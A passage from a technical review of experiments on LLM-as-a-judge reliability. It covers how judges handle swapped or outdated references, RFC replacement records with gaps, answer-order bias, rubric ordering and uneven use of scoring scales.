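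The reasoning seems to have given the judge a chance to notice an absurd reference and act on it. Lehmann is not absurd, so there is less to notice. Absurdity can't be the whole explanation, though, because step-by-step reasoning reduced the random-swap gap on PopQA from 27.1 to 15.7. It is also unclear why GPT-4o did worse on SciQ when asked to reason, while models trained to reason did much better. Training may teach a model to return to its instructions as it reasons, but the experiment doesn't test this.

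The wording of the basic template also heavily affects the results. With a grading prompt from an earlier study of question answering, GPT-4o's random-swap gap was 45.0 points on FreshQA and 74.3 on SciQ. With a different prompt, the same judge's gap on the same SciQ questions was only 34.1. Knowing which model did the judging is therefore not enough to tell how far it followed the references.

### Why fast-changing facts show the smallest gap

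The researchers averaged the gap separately for FreshQA's never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing questions. Judges followed the swapped reference best on the fast-changing questions and worst on those about long-standing facts. SciQ fits this pattern, because its science facts rarely change and it had the largest gaps of the four datasets.

The likely explanation is that judges memorize facts less firmly when those facts keep changing. Training text contains many different values for a share price but only one chemical symbol for gold, so a judge is less likely to reject a new share price. Another possible explanation is that answers to fast-changing questions may more often be numbers, and a randomly chosen number usually looks less absurd than a randomly chosen person. The difference could also be due to chance, because each group holds only a modest share of FreshQA's 452 questions.

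This undermines the simple claim that judges fail most on changing facts. Judges may be most reliable on the fastest-changing facts when the prompt contains a current reference, because their own beliefs about those facts are weak. Without a reference, they have only those weak beliefs to grade by. Even with a reference, slow-changing facts such as the engineer's employer are probably harder, because judges are more likely to put a firm belief ahead of the reference.

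Question-answering studies disagree on whether models adopt supplied text more readily for facts that change over time. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that facts with several competing values in the model's weights were harder to update. On another benchmark, MuLan, changing facts were easier to update. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results. On DYNAMICQA's questions, Llama 2 Chat adopted the value in the supplied text for 73% of static facts and 58% of changing ones. On MuLan's, it adopted the new value for 39% of static facts and 52% of changing ones.

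The results disagree partly because the two benchmarks define a changing fact differently. DYNAMICQA counts Wikipedia edits, and Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of its 2,495 changing facts had only one more edit than the static ones. Some of those edits were probably corrections or rewordings. MuLan uses relations whose value depends on the date, so its result seems more relevant to a judge. However, that result didn't hold for every model. Among three sizes of Gemma 3, changing facts were clearly easier to update only for the middle one, and the difference was under one point for the other two. Dey and colleagues regard the question as open.

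### GPT-4o against human graders

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) noticed the same problem while building a test of knowledge conflicts for *Task Matters*. One of their source datasets used an LLM judge to compare free-text answers with a reference, and the judge made mistakes when the reference contradicted its memory. They had GPT-4o and two human annotators grade the same 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa was 0.90 between the two annotators and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and an annotator. The prompt, the best of several they had tried, told GPT-4o not to check facts and to assume that the reference was right.

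With only 50 answers, a few verdicts could account for much of that difference, and kappa doesn't show how many of the disagreements came from the judge's beliefs. The published example is also debatable. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes." The answer agreed and, following the supplied passage, recommended sanding down the tooth and applying motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This broke the instructions, but many people would also hesitate to pass that answer.

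Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, but as a reader answering multiple-choice questions rather than as a grader. When told to answer only from a passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages that contradicted its memory than with passages that agreed with it. When told to ignore the passage and answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradicting one, and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. The model did not fully follow either instruction, and it had more trouble ignoring the passage than ignoring its memory.

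They suggest that more advanced models may make the bias in judging worse, citing the fall to 33.7%. That figure seems to be evidence against this, since it shows a model accepting plausible text, and a judge that did the same would follow the reference. The 31-point drop is better evidence for their concern. Still, GPT-5 had almost no trouble when the task was judging. Comparing an answer with a short reference may be easier than drawing an answer from a passage designed to be unbelievable.

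Their experiments on prompts are also useful for judges. Stronger wording didn't reliably help, and OLMo2-7B's average score fell from 44.5 to 30.8 when a neutral instruction was replaced by one with "MUST" in capitals. Repeating the passage made models rely on it more, about as much as adding an explanation of why it was right. An evaluator could easily try repeating the reference in a judge's prompt.

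### From artificial swaps to real updates

In ordinary use, most references agree with the judge's memory, so failures of this kind should be rare. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a hand check of 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave using normal references. Only one was wrong; in it, the judge had ignored the reference and relied on its memory. A test full of recently changed facts would contain many more conflicts, but these would differ from the artificial ones in several ways.

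A random swap produces a reference that was never true and often couldn't be. A real update usually produces a believable one, because engineers move between companies. Plausible swaps are closer to real updates, and GPT-5's instructions for writing them suggested naming someone who had held the same title at another time. But with a plausible swap the judge's belief is right and the reference is wrong, which is the reverse of a real update. With a real update, the judge may also have seen early reports of the change, or nothing about the new value.

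In a different paper also called *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested models on real changes. They took recently updated facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gave the models text that contradicted what they had learned. The models often remarked that a fact might have changed when it really had, and almost never did so for stable facts, but this rarely affected their final answers. Smaller models seldom noticed the conflict, while larger ones noticed it but failed to act on it. Prompting the models to consider whether a fact could change made them remark on change more often but did not improve their accuracy. The models were answering questions rather than judging, so the result may not carry over to judges, but it is a reason not to assume that believable updates are harmless.

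The swapped-reference test also defines following the reference as correct. This suits an evaluator whose reference is current, but it is less clearly right when the reference says that Bing Russell is Mowgli's enemy, because a judge that objects has found a real error. Whether a judge should ever override its reference depends on how often references are wrong, and a judge that never objects will defer to faulty ones.

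The table shows the scores the judge would report if some of these measured error rates applied to the earlier example of Fresh and Stale, in which 30% of the items had changed. Here, the judge has a current reference for every item and makes mistakes only on the changed ones, by rejecting current answers or accepting old ones.

| Source of the judge's error rates | Current answers accepted | Old answers accepted | Fresh's score | Stale's score |
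|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 90% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o, FreshQA, plausible swaps | 79.9% | 0.7% | 84.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, FreshQA, random swaps | 34.6% | 6.0% | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o, SciQ, random swaps | 14.0% | 14.5% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B reasoning, SciQ, random swaps | 92.7% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% |

The second row is probably the closest to a real update, and there the ranking is correct, though Fresh's lead shrinks from 23.5 points to about 18. The ranking reverses only in the last row, which uses the rates for random swaps on science facts, the swaps that least resemble real updates. It reverses by a fraction of a point, this time because the judge accepts so many of Stale's old answers. A current reference therefore removes most of the damage in this example, even with GPT-4o, which had the largest gap of the thirteen judges on plausible FreshQA swaps.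 The judge could still misrank two systems only a few points apart.

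## Experiments in which the judge is told what is current

An evaluator can also give a judge a record of what has changed, such as a register of replaced regulations or a staff directory with start and end dates. These records are rarely complete. If nobody has entered the engineer's move, the directory still lists her at A. A judge that relies on it will then pass an outdated answer, even when a newer page in the same prompt places her at B. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) measured how often this happens with technical standards.

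The standards are Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force sets out how the internet works. When a new RFC replaces an old one, the publisher's index records the replacement. Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements at random from the simplest cases, in which exactly one new RFC had replaced the old one. The judge had to catch answers that cited the replaced document. The index supplied the answer key, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

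### Four answers from one replacement

RFC 6312, published in July 2011, is about mobile networks and IPv6. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later, with the same title and an identical abstract. Every question in the test asks which document specifies a given subject on a given date. Each link between a document and its replacement produces three answers to judge, and a fourth comes from a matched pair of other documents.

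| Item | Answer to judge | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312, as of October 2026 | Reject, because RFC 6342 has replaced it |
| Control | RFC 6342, as of October 2026 | Accept |
| Date control | RFC 6312, as of a date before RFC 6342 existed | Accept |
| Decoy | RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updated but did not replace | Accept |

(The decoy shown is one of the 48 in the test, but may not be the one matched to this link.) In the engineer's case, the fault would be answering "She works at A" when asked about today, and the date control would be the same answer about a year when she did work there. The decoy would involve a colleague who has taken a second job at B without leaving A.

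A judge that objects to every old document will catch the fault but fail the date control. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls as no longer or not yet valid. Its catch rate alone would have made it look about as good as the strongest judges. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false alarms from 43 to 5. The decoy exposes judges that use a different shortcut, rejecting any document that appears next to a newer one on the same subject.

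*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for paired tests of this kind. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't matter and change it when an edit does. Judges that were steady on the first measure, scoring 0.945 out of 1, scored only 0.319 on the second.

### Why a catch needs the right reason

Along with its verdict, the judge reports any problems as findings. For each finding, it must name the affected document and pick a reason from a fixed list that includes "superseded", "not yet published", "content error" and "unsupported". Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge named the cited RFC in a finding and gave "superseded" as the reason. On correct answers, they counted a false alarm when the judge wrongly called a document superseded or not yet published.

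This rule excludes objections made for the wrong reason, which were common. When the judges had both documents but no record, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 correct answers that cited the new RFC, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B objected to 19 each. None of these objections was about whether the document was current. They may have come from the question format, since the question gives the old document's title and the answer cites a different number. A judge that objects this often will also object to many faults, and without the rule it would be credited with catching them. In the pilot, Gemini objected to all 24 faults when it saw only the citation, but it gave the right reason for 11.

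### With a correct record and with a damaged one

In the main experiment, the judge always saw the title, date and abstract of both RFCs. Shah and colleagues had removed any sentence in the abstracts that said one RFC replaced the other or that named the other document, so the judge had to infer the replacement. In some versions, the prompt also included one line from an amendment record that gave the cited document's status on the date in question.

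With a correct record, Gemma caught 47 of the 48 faults and the other three judges caught all 48. A lookup in the record, with no language model, would also catch all 48, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability. The record did help the judges with the 48 decoys, which it correctly listed as in force. False alarms fell from 8 to 0 for GPT-5.5, from 6 to 0 for both Gemini and Gemma, and from 9 to 4 for Claude.

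Shah and colleagues then removed half of the links at random. For each removed link, the record listed the replaced document as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 gap faults were caught. A lookup catches none of them. A second random draw also removed 24 links, 12 of which had been removed in the first draw.

| Judge | First draw, texts alone | First draw, texts and record | Second draw, texts alone | Second draw, texts and record |
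|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 19 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

With the record, every judge caught fewer faults in both draws, and none caught a fault it had missed without the record. Across the 36 different links in the two draws, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. One of Gemini's misses was an answer citing RFC 1142, even though the replacement document's title, "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", strongly implies that RFC 1142 is out of date.

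On the first draw, nearly all of the misses were replies with no finding at all (all 23 of Gemini's, all 15 of GPT-5.5's, all 24 of Gemma's and 13 of Claude's 15), so a person reading them would have had no hint of a problem. This may be because the list of reasons had no entry for a record that contradicts the documents. Shah and colleagues added one in a later exploratory run. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 gap faults, so it had often detected the conflict. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never, although Claude's ordinary catches rose from 9 to 13.

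These counts also allow a rough estimate of how complete a record has to be. Suppose it is missing a random share m of all replacements. Gemini caught every fault whose link was still in the record and 1 in 24 of the others, so it would catch 1 − (23/24)m of all faults. From the texts alone it caught 43 of 48, or about 90%. The record therefore lowers Gemini's catch rate once more than about 11% of replacements are missing. The same threshold is about 7% for GPT-5.5 and a third or a little more for Gemma and Claude, which caught fewer faults from the texts alone. These figures are loose because there were so few items, and they ignore the false alarms that a record prevents. Still, a record that is a year out of date could easily be missing a tenth of recent changes.

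### Changing how the record is presented

Shah and colleagues reworded the damaged record's "in force" line in three ways. The first version read "no replacement recorded", which is true. The second kept "in force" but changed the heading to describe the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger. The third kept the original heading and added a warning that the record omits some replacements. The table gives catches on the 24 gap faults from the first draw, with false alarms on the 48 decoys in brackets.

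| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

The true wording barely helped, so an omission was enough to mislead the judges, even without a false statement. The note and the warning restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. Claude had only eight to recover, and its improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

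After the warning, the false alarms returned along with the catches. A judge that weighed the record against the documents would have had no reason to reject more decoys, because on decoys the record and the publisher agree. Shah and colleagues conclude that the three judges probably stopped relying on the record and went back to the texts. This seems right, and it means that a warning mostly determines which source the judge trusts.

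Some warnings work even less well. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed judges a low score supposedly given by an earlier judge, and the scores of seven of the eight models moved towards it. Telling the judge to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect in the case they tested. The warning about the RFC record described a specific, real defect, and the judge could see the contrary evidence in the same prompt. Either difference might explain why that warning worked better.

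An evaluator could also run a lookup in the record, run the judge separately on the texts alone, and reject any answer that fails either check. The published counts imply that, on the first draw, this would catch 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. With the warning, Gemini caught 46, GPT-5.5 47, Claude 41 and Gemma 29, so separate checks would do at least as well with every judge and much better with Gemma. But they would bring back all of the text-only false alarms on decoys, including five that Gemma did not raise under the warning.

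*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) offers some support for separate checks in a related task, where language models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. The models accepted false assurances that a safety check was present more readily than false warnings that one was missing. Prompt instructions didn't reliably fix this. Verifying each note in a separate call, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. A record that lists an outdated document as in force is also a false assurance, and the judges in the RFC test mostly accepted it.

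### What the judges may be recognising

The catches from texts alone also need some caution, because a new RFC often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, and the judges may have treated this resemblance as evidence of replacement. The titles are nearly identical in 33 of the 48 links, and each judge caught between 29 and 33 of the faults in those links. In the other 15, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Every decoy that a judge wrongly rejected also had a title close to its neighbour's.

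Shah and colleagues matched the decoys to the links on title similarity and dates but not on abstract similarity, and they noticed only after the runs that it differed greatly. Among pairs with the same title, median abstract similarity was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys. The decoys therefore rule out the crudest shortcut, but they can't show that a judge identified a replacement by reasoning. Some rejected decoys are also debatable. For example, all four judges rejected RFC 6810, but its update defines a new version of the same protocol, and a reader might well prefer the newer document.

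Relying on resemblance is sensible with RFCs, but it might fail with other documents. A contract amendment can look nothing like the contract it changes, and an announcement that the engineer has joined B needn't resemble her old staff page at A. Judges might catch fewer outdated answers from such texts even with an intact record, so damaging the record would prevent fewer catches.

The test also covers only the replacement of whole documents in one collection of technical standards. It leaves out partial amendments and chains of several replacements, and the judges saw abstracts instead of full texts. Links went missing at random, but in real records the most recent changes are probably the most likely to be missing. The choice of links also affects the results. In the pilot, which used a different set of gap faults, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts, but in the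 main run it kept only 9 of 17. The general drop looks reliable because it appeared with four judges on both draws, but the ranking of the judges does not.

Shah and colleagues wrote down their main hypotheses and tests before the main runs, but in a private repository, so outsiders can't check the plan as they could a public registration. The release lists the commit times and includes every judge reply. The researchers disclose that an AI assistant from Claude's developer drafted the plan and wrote the test software. The assistant's involvement probably matters little to the main result, because correctness is determined by the publisher's index and all four judges received identical prompts.

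### Overriding and deferring

In the swapped-reference test, GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference it had been given. Here, newer judges followed a one-line record even when two documents in the prompt contradicted it. Both results could be explained if judges are more likely to override supplied text when their memory of the subject is strong. Most models' training data probably includes a great deal about famous goalkeepers and little about which RFC replaced which.

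Earlier work gives this explanation some support. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models documents with altered facts and found that a model adopted the altered value more often when it was less confident in its own answer. The explanation also fits the finding in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges followed swapped references most readily on fast-changing facts. But applying it to the RFC results is an inference, because the reference in that study contradicted the judge's memory, while the record in the RFC test contradicted documents in the prompt. Neither test varied how firmly a judge remembered that a particular document had been replaced.

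The limited evidence on this point counts against the explanation. In the pilot, Gemini gave the right reason for 11 of 24 faults from the citation alone, so it seems to have remembered nearly half of the replacements. For 12 of those 24 links, the pilot's damaged record listed the old document as in force. Gemini caught all 12 from the texts and none with the record. Unless the 11 it remembered were almost entirely among the other 12 links, it deferred to the record on replacements it knew about. Gemini may instead have guessed from the citations that any old standard has been replaced by now, and the pilot had no decoys to test for this. Comparing judges doesn't support the explanation either. Gemini did better than Claude or Gemma from citations alone, yet adding the record reduced its catches the most.

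Studies of models that answer questions point the same way. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected recommendations that had since been reversed, in medicine, law and other fields, and showed models one outdated document about each. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any document, and the outdated one overturned 74 of those answers. Knowing the current fact was little protection. (Instructions account for part of this effect in general. For two smaller models, telling them to follow the document roughly doubled the share of answers it overturned, from 37% to 75% and from 30% to 66%.)

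Jeripity Venkata found that when a false statement simply preceded the question, the subject's fame made almost no difference to whether models adopted the statement. GPT-5.5 adopted it for 99.3% of the least-known subjects and 98.7% of the best-known. Llama 4 Maverick was the only one of five models that clearly resisted more on famous subjects, where its adoption rate fell from 94.7% to 72%. For the other four, fame mattered mainly when the prompt called on the model's own knowledge.

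Two other differences between the tests may explain more, the first being the age of the judges. GPT-5 almost always followed swapped references, so newer judges may rely more on whatever the prompt contains. This helps when the reference is current but is a weakness when a record has gaps.

The second difference is plausibility. A random swap could name an actor as Mowgli's enemy, but "in force" is a believable status for almost any standard. Wu and colleagues saw the same contrast within one test, which asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of a drug. The model answered 20 mg from memory, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg from an altered document, but not 300 mg. If plausibility explains the difference, an outdated record is hard for a judge to handle because its entries were once true and still look reasonable.

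Stating when a fact stopped being true seems to help. Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 cases in which advice had been reversed, keeping the same old document in the prompt and changing only the date of the question. The dates alone had little effect, even though the document was dated too. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. In the engineer example, a directory entry with the date she left A would probably help a judge much more than two dated pages, but such an entry exists only if someone recorded that she left.

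A direct test of the memory explanation would use the same judges for both kinds of conflict. It would first prompt each judge, without documents, to state whether each RFC had been replaced and by which one. It would then compare the judge's losses on the replacements it identified correctly with its losses on the rest.

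## Experiments on answer order, rubrics and scoring scales

A judge's verdict depends on the layout of the prompt as well as the facts in it. Moving an answer from second place to first can make it win. Reordering the score descriptions in a rubric can change a score, and replacing the judge with a newer model can shift all the scores. Researchers have mostly studied these problems on writing, chat and reasoning tasks, where no fact had changed. Their remedies make judges more consistent, but a judge that relies on outdated information, such as the engineer's old job at A, can still make the same mistake every time.

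### Position bias and the swap test

Suppose a judge sees "She works at A" as the first response and "She works at B" as the second, and then sees the same two answers in the opposite order. The order has no bearing on where she works, so a judge that picks the first response both times, or the second both times, has contradicted itself. This check is the swap test, and it gives a flip rate:

flip rate = pairs on which the judge picks the same position in both orders / all pairs tested

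Zheng and colleagues described the effect of answer order on LLM judges in 2023, in the paper that introduced the MT-Bench question set. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as one of three biases they found in judges of chat assistants. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers of two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions. Reversing the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions (46%). With ChatGPT as the judge, it changed the verdict on 66 (83%). The prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its decision.

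*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test on later models. Four language models wrote summaries of about the same length for 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges compared the summaries in pairs and had to pick a winner. The article came before the summaries in half of the prompts and after them in the rest. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position twice. The two figures for each layout add up to its flip rate.

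| Judge | Article first: first position twice | Article first: second position twice | Summaries first: first position twice | Summaries first: second position twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The flip rates range from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, so the direction of the bias isn't a fixed trait of the model. If the same holds when a dated source replaces the article, the answer nearest the source would have a small unearned advantage.

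Answer order still affects some stronger models. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave judges two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one of them with a planted flaw. Judges often chose the sound version in only one of the two orders, usually when it came first. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. The model could evidently find the flaw, but its choice still depended partly on which version it read first.

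### Two orders, ties and statistical correction

The simplest remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and combine the results. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this by turning each verdict into a number, from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for a particular answer and b is its preference for the first position, then

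verdict with that answer first = q + b

verdict with that answer second = −q + b

Each verdict is scored by how strongly it favors the answer shown first. Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, the judge's preference between the answers, and half their sum is b, its preference for the first position. Suppose the judge calls "She works at B" slightly better when it comes first (+1), but calls "She works at A" much better when that comes first (+2). Then q for B is −0.5 and b is 1.5, so the judge slightly prefers A and strongly prefers the first position. Someone who ran only the first comparison would have recorded a win for B.

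Wang and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with human annotators more often when they sampled both answer orders instead of repeating one. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 60.9% of questions with six samples in a single order, and on 62.5% with three samples in each order, at the same cost. That gain is small on 80 questions, but ChatGPT's was larger, from 55.6% to 58.7%.

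In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) give a formal reason to let judges declare ties. If a judge must always choose and splits its choices evenly, those choices are consistent with any share of hidden ties. The data therefore can't show whether the judge had real but divided preferences or considered nearly every pair a tie.

An "Equal" option on its own made Zarei and colleagues' judges less consistent in six of the eight settings, counting pairs as inconsistent when a judge answered "Equal" in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its disagreement between orders rose from 53% to 70% with the article first. The option worked best when the judge assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. Zarei and colleagues report that the option and the written analysis together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared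 with criterion-by-criterion judging without either. But that baseline was usually less stable than simply asking which summary was better. Compared with that simpler question, disagreement fell in seven settings (from 53% to 18% in the best case) and rose from 28% to 36% in the other. More than half of the comparisons also ended as ties in both orders.

Written reasoning doesn't always help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges showed fewer extreme cases of position bias when they didn't write out their reasoning, even where their average bias got worse.

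A tie is reasonable when the judge has no information about where the engineer works, but it still gives the outdated answer half the credit in a ranking.

Statistical correction uses both answer orders to estimate a judge's bias across many comparisons. For example, a judge might prefer B's answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), these are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, is the judge's preference for B without the effect of position, equivalent to choosing B 62% of the time. Half their difference, 0.90, is the effect of coming first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method separates preference from position when the judge's only bias is a constant effect of this kind, and that one order alone isn't enough to separate them.

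Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, put the same idea into a model for ranking systems. Each system i has a score sᵢ from a given judge, and the judge has a single order effect b:

log-odds of preferring i to j = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, or sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second

This model can sometimes recover b even if every pair appears in only one order. Suppose X always appears before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3b. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reversed order, a pooled ranking that ignored order became much worse. DIAL's ranking stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges whose verdicts depended only on position.

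The next table applies this formula to the engineer, with b = 1 and invented preferences. The calculation treats the judge's verdicts in the two orders as independent.

| Judge's belief | Preference for B (log-odds) | Picks B when B is first | Picks B when B is second | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She works at B | 3 | 98% | 88% | 13% |
| None | 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| She works at A | −3 | 12% | 2% | 13% |

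The judge with the outdated belief does exactly as well on the swap test as the judge with the current one. Discarding every pair on which a judge flips would remove 61% of the pairs from the judge with no belief but only 13% from the outdated judge, so most of the outdated verdicts would remain. Averaging the two orders leaves the judge with no belief choosing each answer half the time and the outdated judge choosing B only 7% of the time. DIAL would recover the outdated judge's preference for A. DIAL's second stage adjusts rankings with a small number of human comparisons, which could help if the people making them knew about the move.

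### Rubrics as multiple-choice questions

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so there is no answer order to swap. But the rubric often lists a description for each score, and choosing among those descriptions is much like answering a multiple-choice question. Prometheus 2, a family of open judge models from 2024, grades against rubrics of this kind. FLASK, from 2023, split overall quality into separate skills, such as factuality and readability.

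In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the score descriptions affects the score. They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders: the five rotations of 1 to 5 (such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2) and the five rotations of 5 to 1. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge that responds only to the descriptions should choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often.

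Averaging a judge's scores over the ten orders is designed to remove its preference for a position. Averaging improved agreement with human scores in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias, and did not make it significantly worse in any. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Three different orders gave 70% of the improvement, while repeating the usual order ten times gave 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

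The order also influenced which answer won. Comparing the usual order with the average over all ten, the top-scoring candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. GPT-OSS-120B, with almost no overall preference for any position, still changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts. Much of this instability is therefore probably variation on individual items, which averaging also reduces. (The judges were all open models, and the researchers had switched off reasoning in the two Qwen models, so the figures may be high for the best current judges.)

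### Separate criteria and dated sources

A single overall score leaves the judge to decide what counts and how much. Separate yes-or-no criteria make those decisions in advance. For the engineer, the two approaches might look like this:

```
Overall:    How accurate is this answer, from 1 to 5?

Separate:   1. Which employer does the answer name?
            2. Does the staff page dated 3 November 2026
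               name the same employer?              yes / no
            3. Does any later source in this prompt
               name a different employer?           yes / no
```

A judge asked "How accurate is this answer?" may rely on its memory of where she works. The second and third criteria are about what a document says, so a judge whose training data ended before her move can still assess both. Ordinary code can then combine the results, so the judge never has to compare its memory with the document. An evaluator could also use live search to check a criterion.

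The judge may still not read the page faithfully, since some judges often rejected answers that matched the supplied reference. But a narrow question leaves less room for what the judge learned in training to affect its answer, and a wrong answer is easier to spot. No experiment seems to have compared the two wordings on changed facts, so this advantage is an inference from how the questions work.

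If one prompt asks for several scores, the judge's general impression of an answer can influence all of them, which educational researchers call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had judges score essays on five competencies. Asking about each competency in a separate call roughly halved the measured halo, from 0.31 to 0.16. When accuracy is scored in the same call as other criteria, a fluent and well-organised answer could get a higher accuracy score than it deserves. Sunkavalli found no good evidence, however, that judges are more prone to the halo effect than trained human raters.

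In Xu and colleagues' tests, the order of the criteria also significantly affected scores for 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and changed one criterion's average by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. For five of the six judges, the preference for options in particular positions was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. However, the two-point scales were shortened versions of longer rubrics for matters of degree, such as how coherent a story is. A factual yes-or-no question probably leaves less room for doubt.

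### When the rubric itself goes out of date

A rubric that contains the answer, such as "Give full marks only if the answer says she works at B," becomes outdated when she leaves B, just as a reference answer would. People may be less likely to notice this in a rubric than in an answer key, because a rubric looks like a permanent instruction rather than data. A safer criterion states a rule, such as "the employer named in the latest supplied record on or before the question's date," and leaves the value to a record that somebody maintains.

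*PromptOps* (2026) treats a wider version of this as a maintenance problem. It defines judge drift as what happens when an unchanged judge agrees less with the intended human policy because the cases or the policy have changed. In experiments with deliberately introduced drift, repeated revisions to the judge's prompt could recover the lost performance, but the results and costs depended on the model, the revision method and the timing.

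Chen and colleagues recommend paired edits to an answer, one changing only the employer and the other only the wording. These edits could show when a rubric needs attention. Chen and colleagues prove that the first result can't be interpreted without the second, because a judge that changed its verdicts at random would also appear to respond to the employer.

### Uneven use of the scale

A score of 4 from one judge can mean something different from a 4 from another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that on a five-point scale one model may use all five values while another effectively uses three. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), individual human raters gave levels 4 and 5 in 25.4% of their essay ratings, while none of the five judges gave those levels in more than 9.3% of its scores for any trait.

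Judges can also be too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reference answer. The preferred responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score just 50.1% of the time.

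A judge that has no information about the engineer would probably also give both "She works at A" and "She works at B" a score of 8.

The choice of scale also affects how closely LLM judges' scores match human scores, although a better scale can't give a judge a fact it lacks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Replacing the judge

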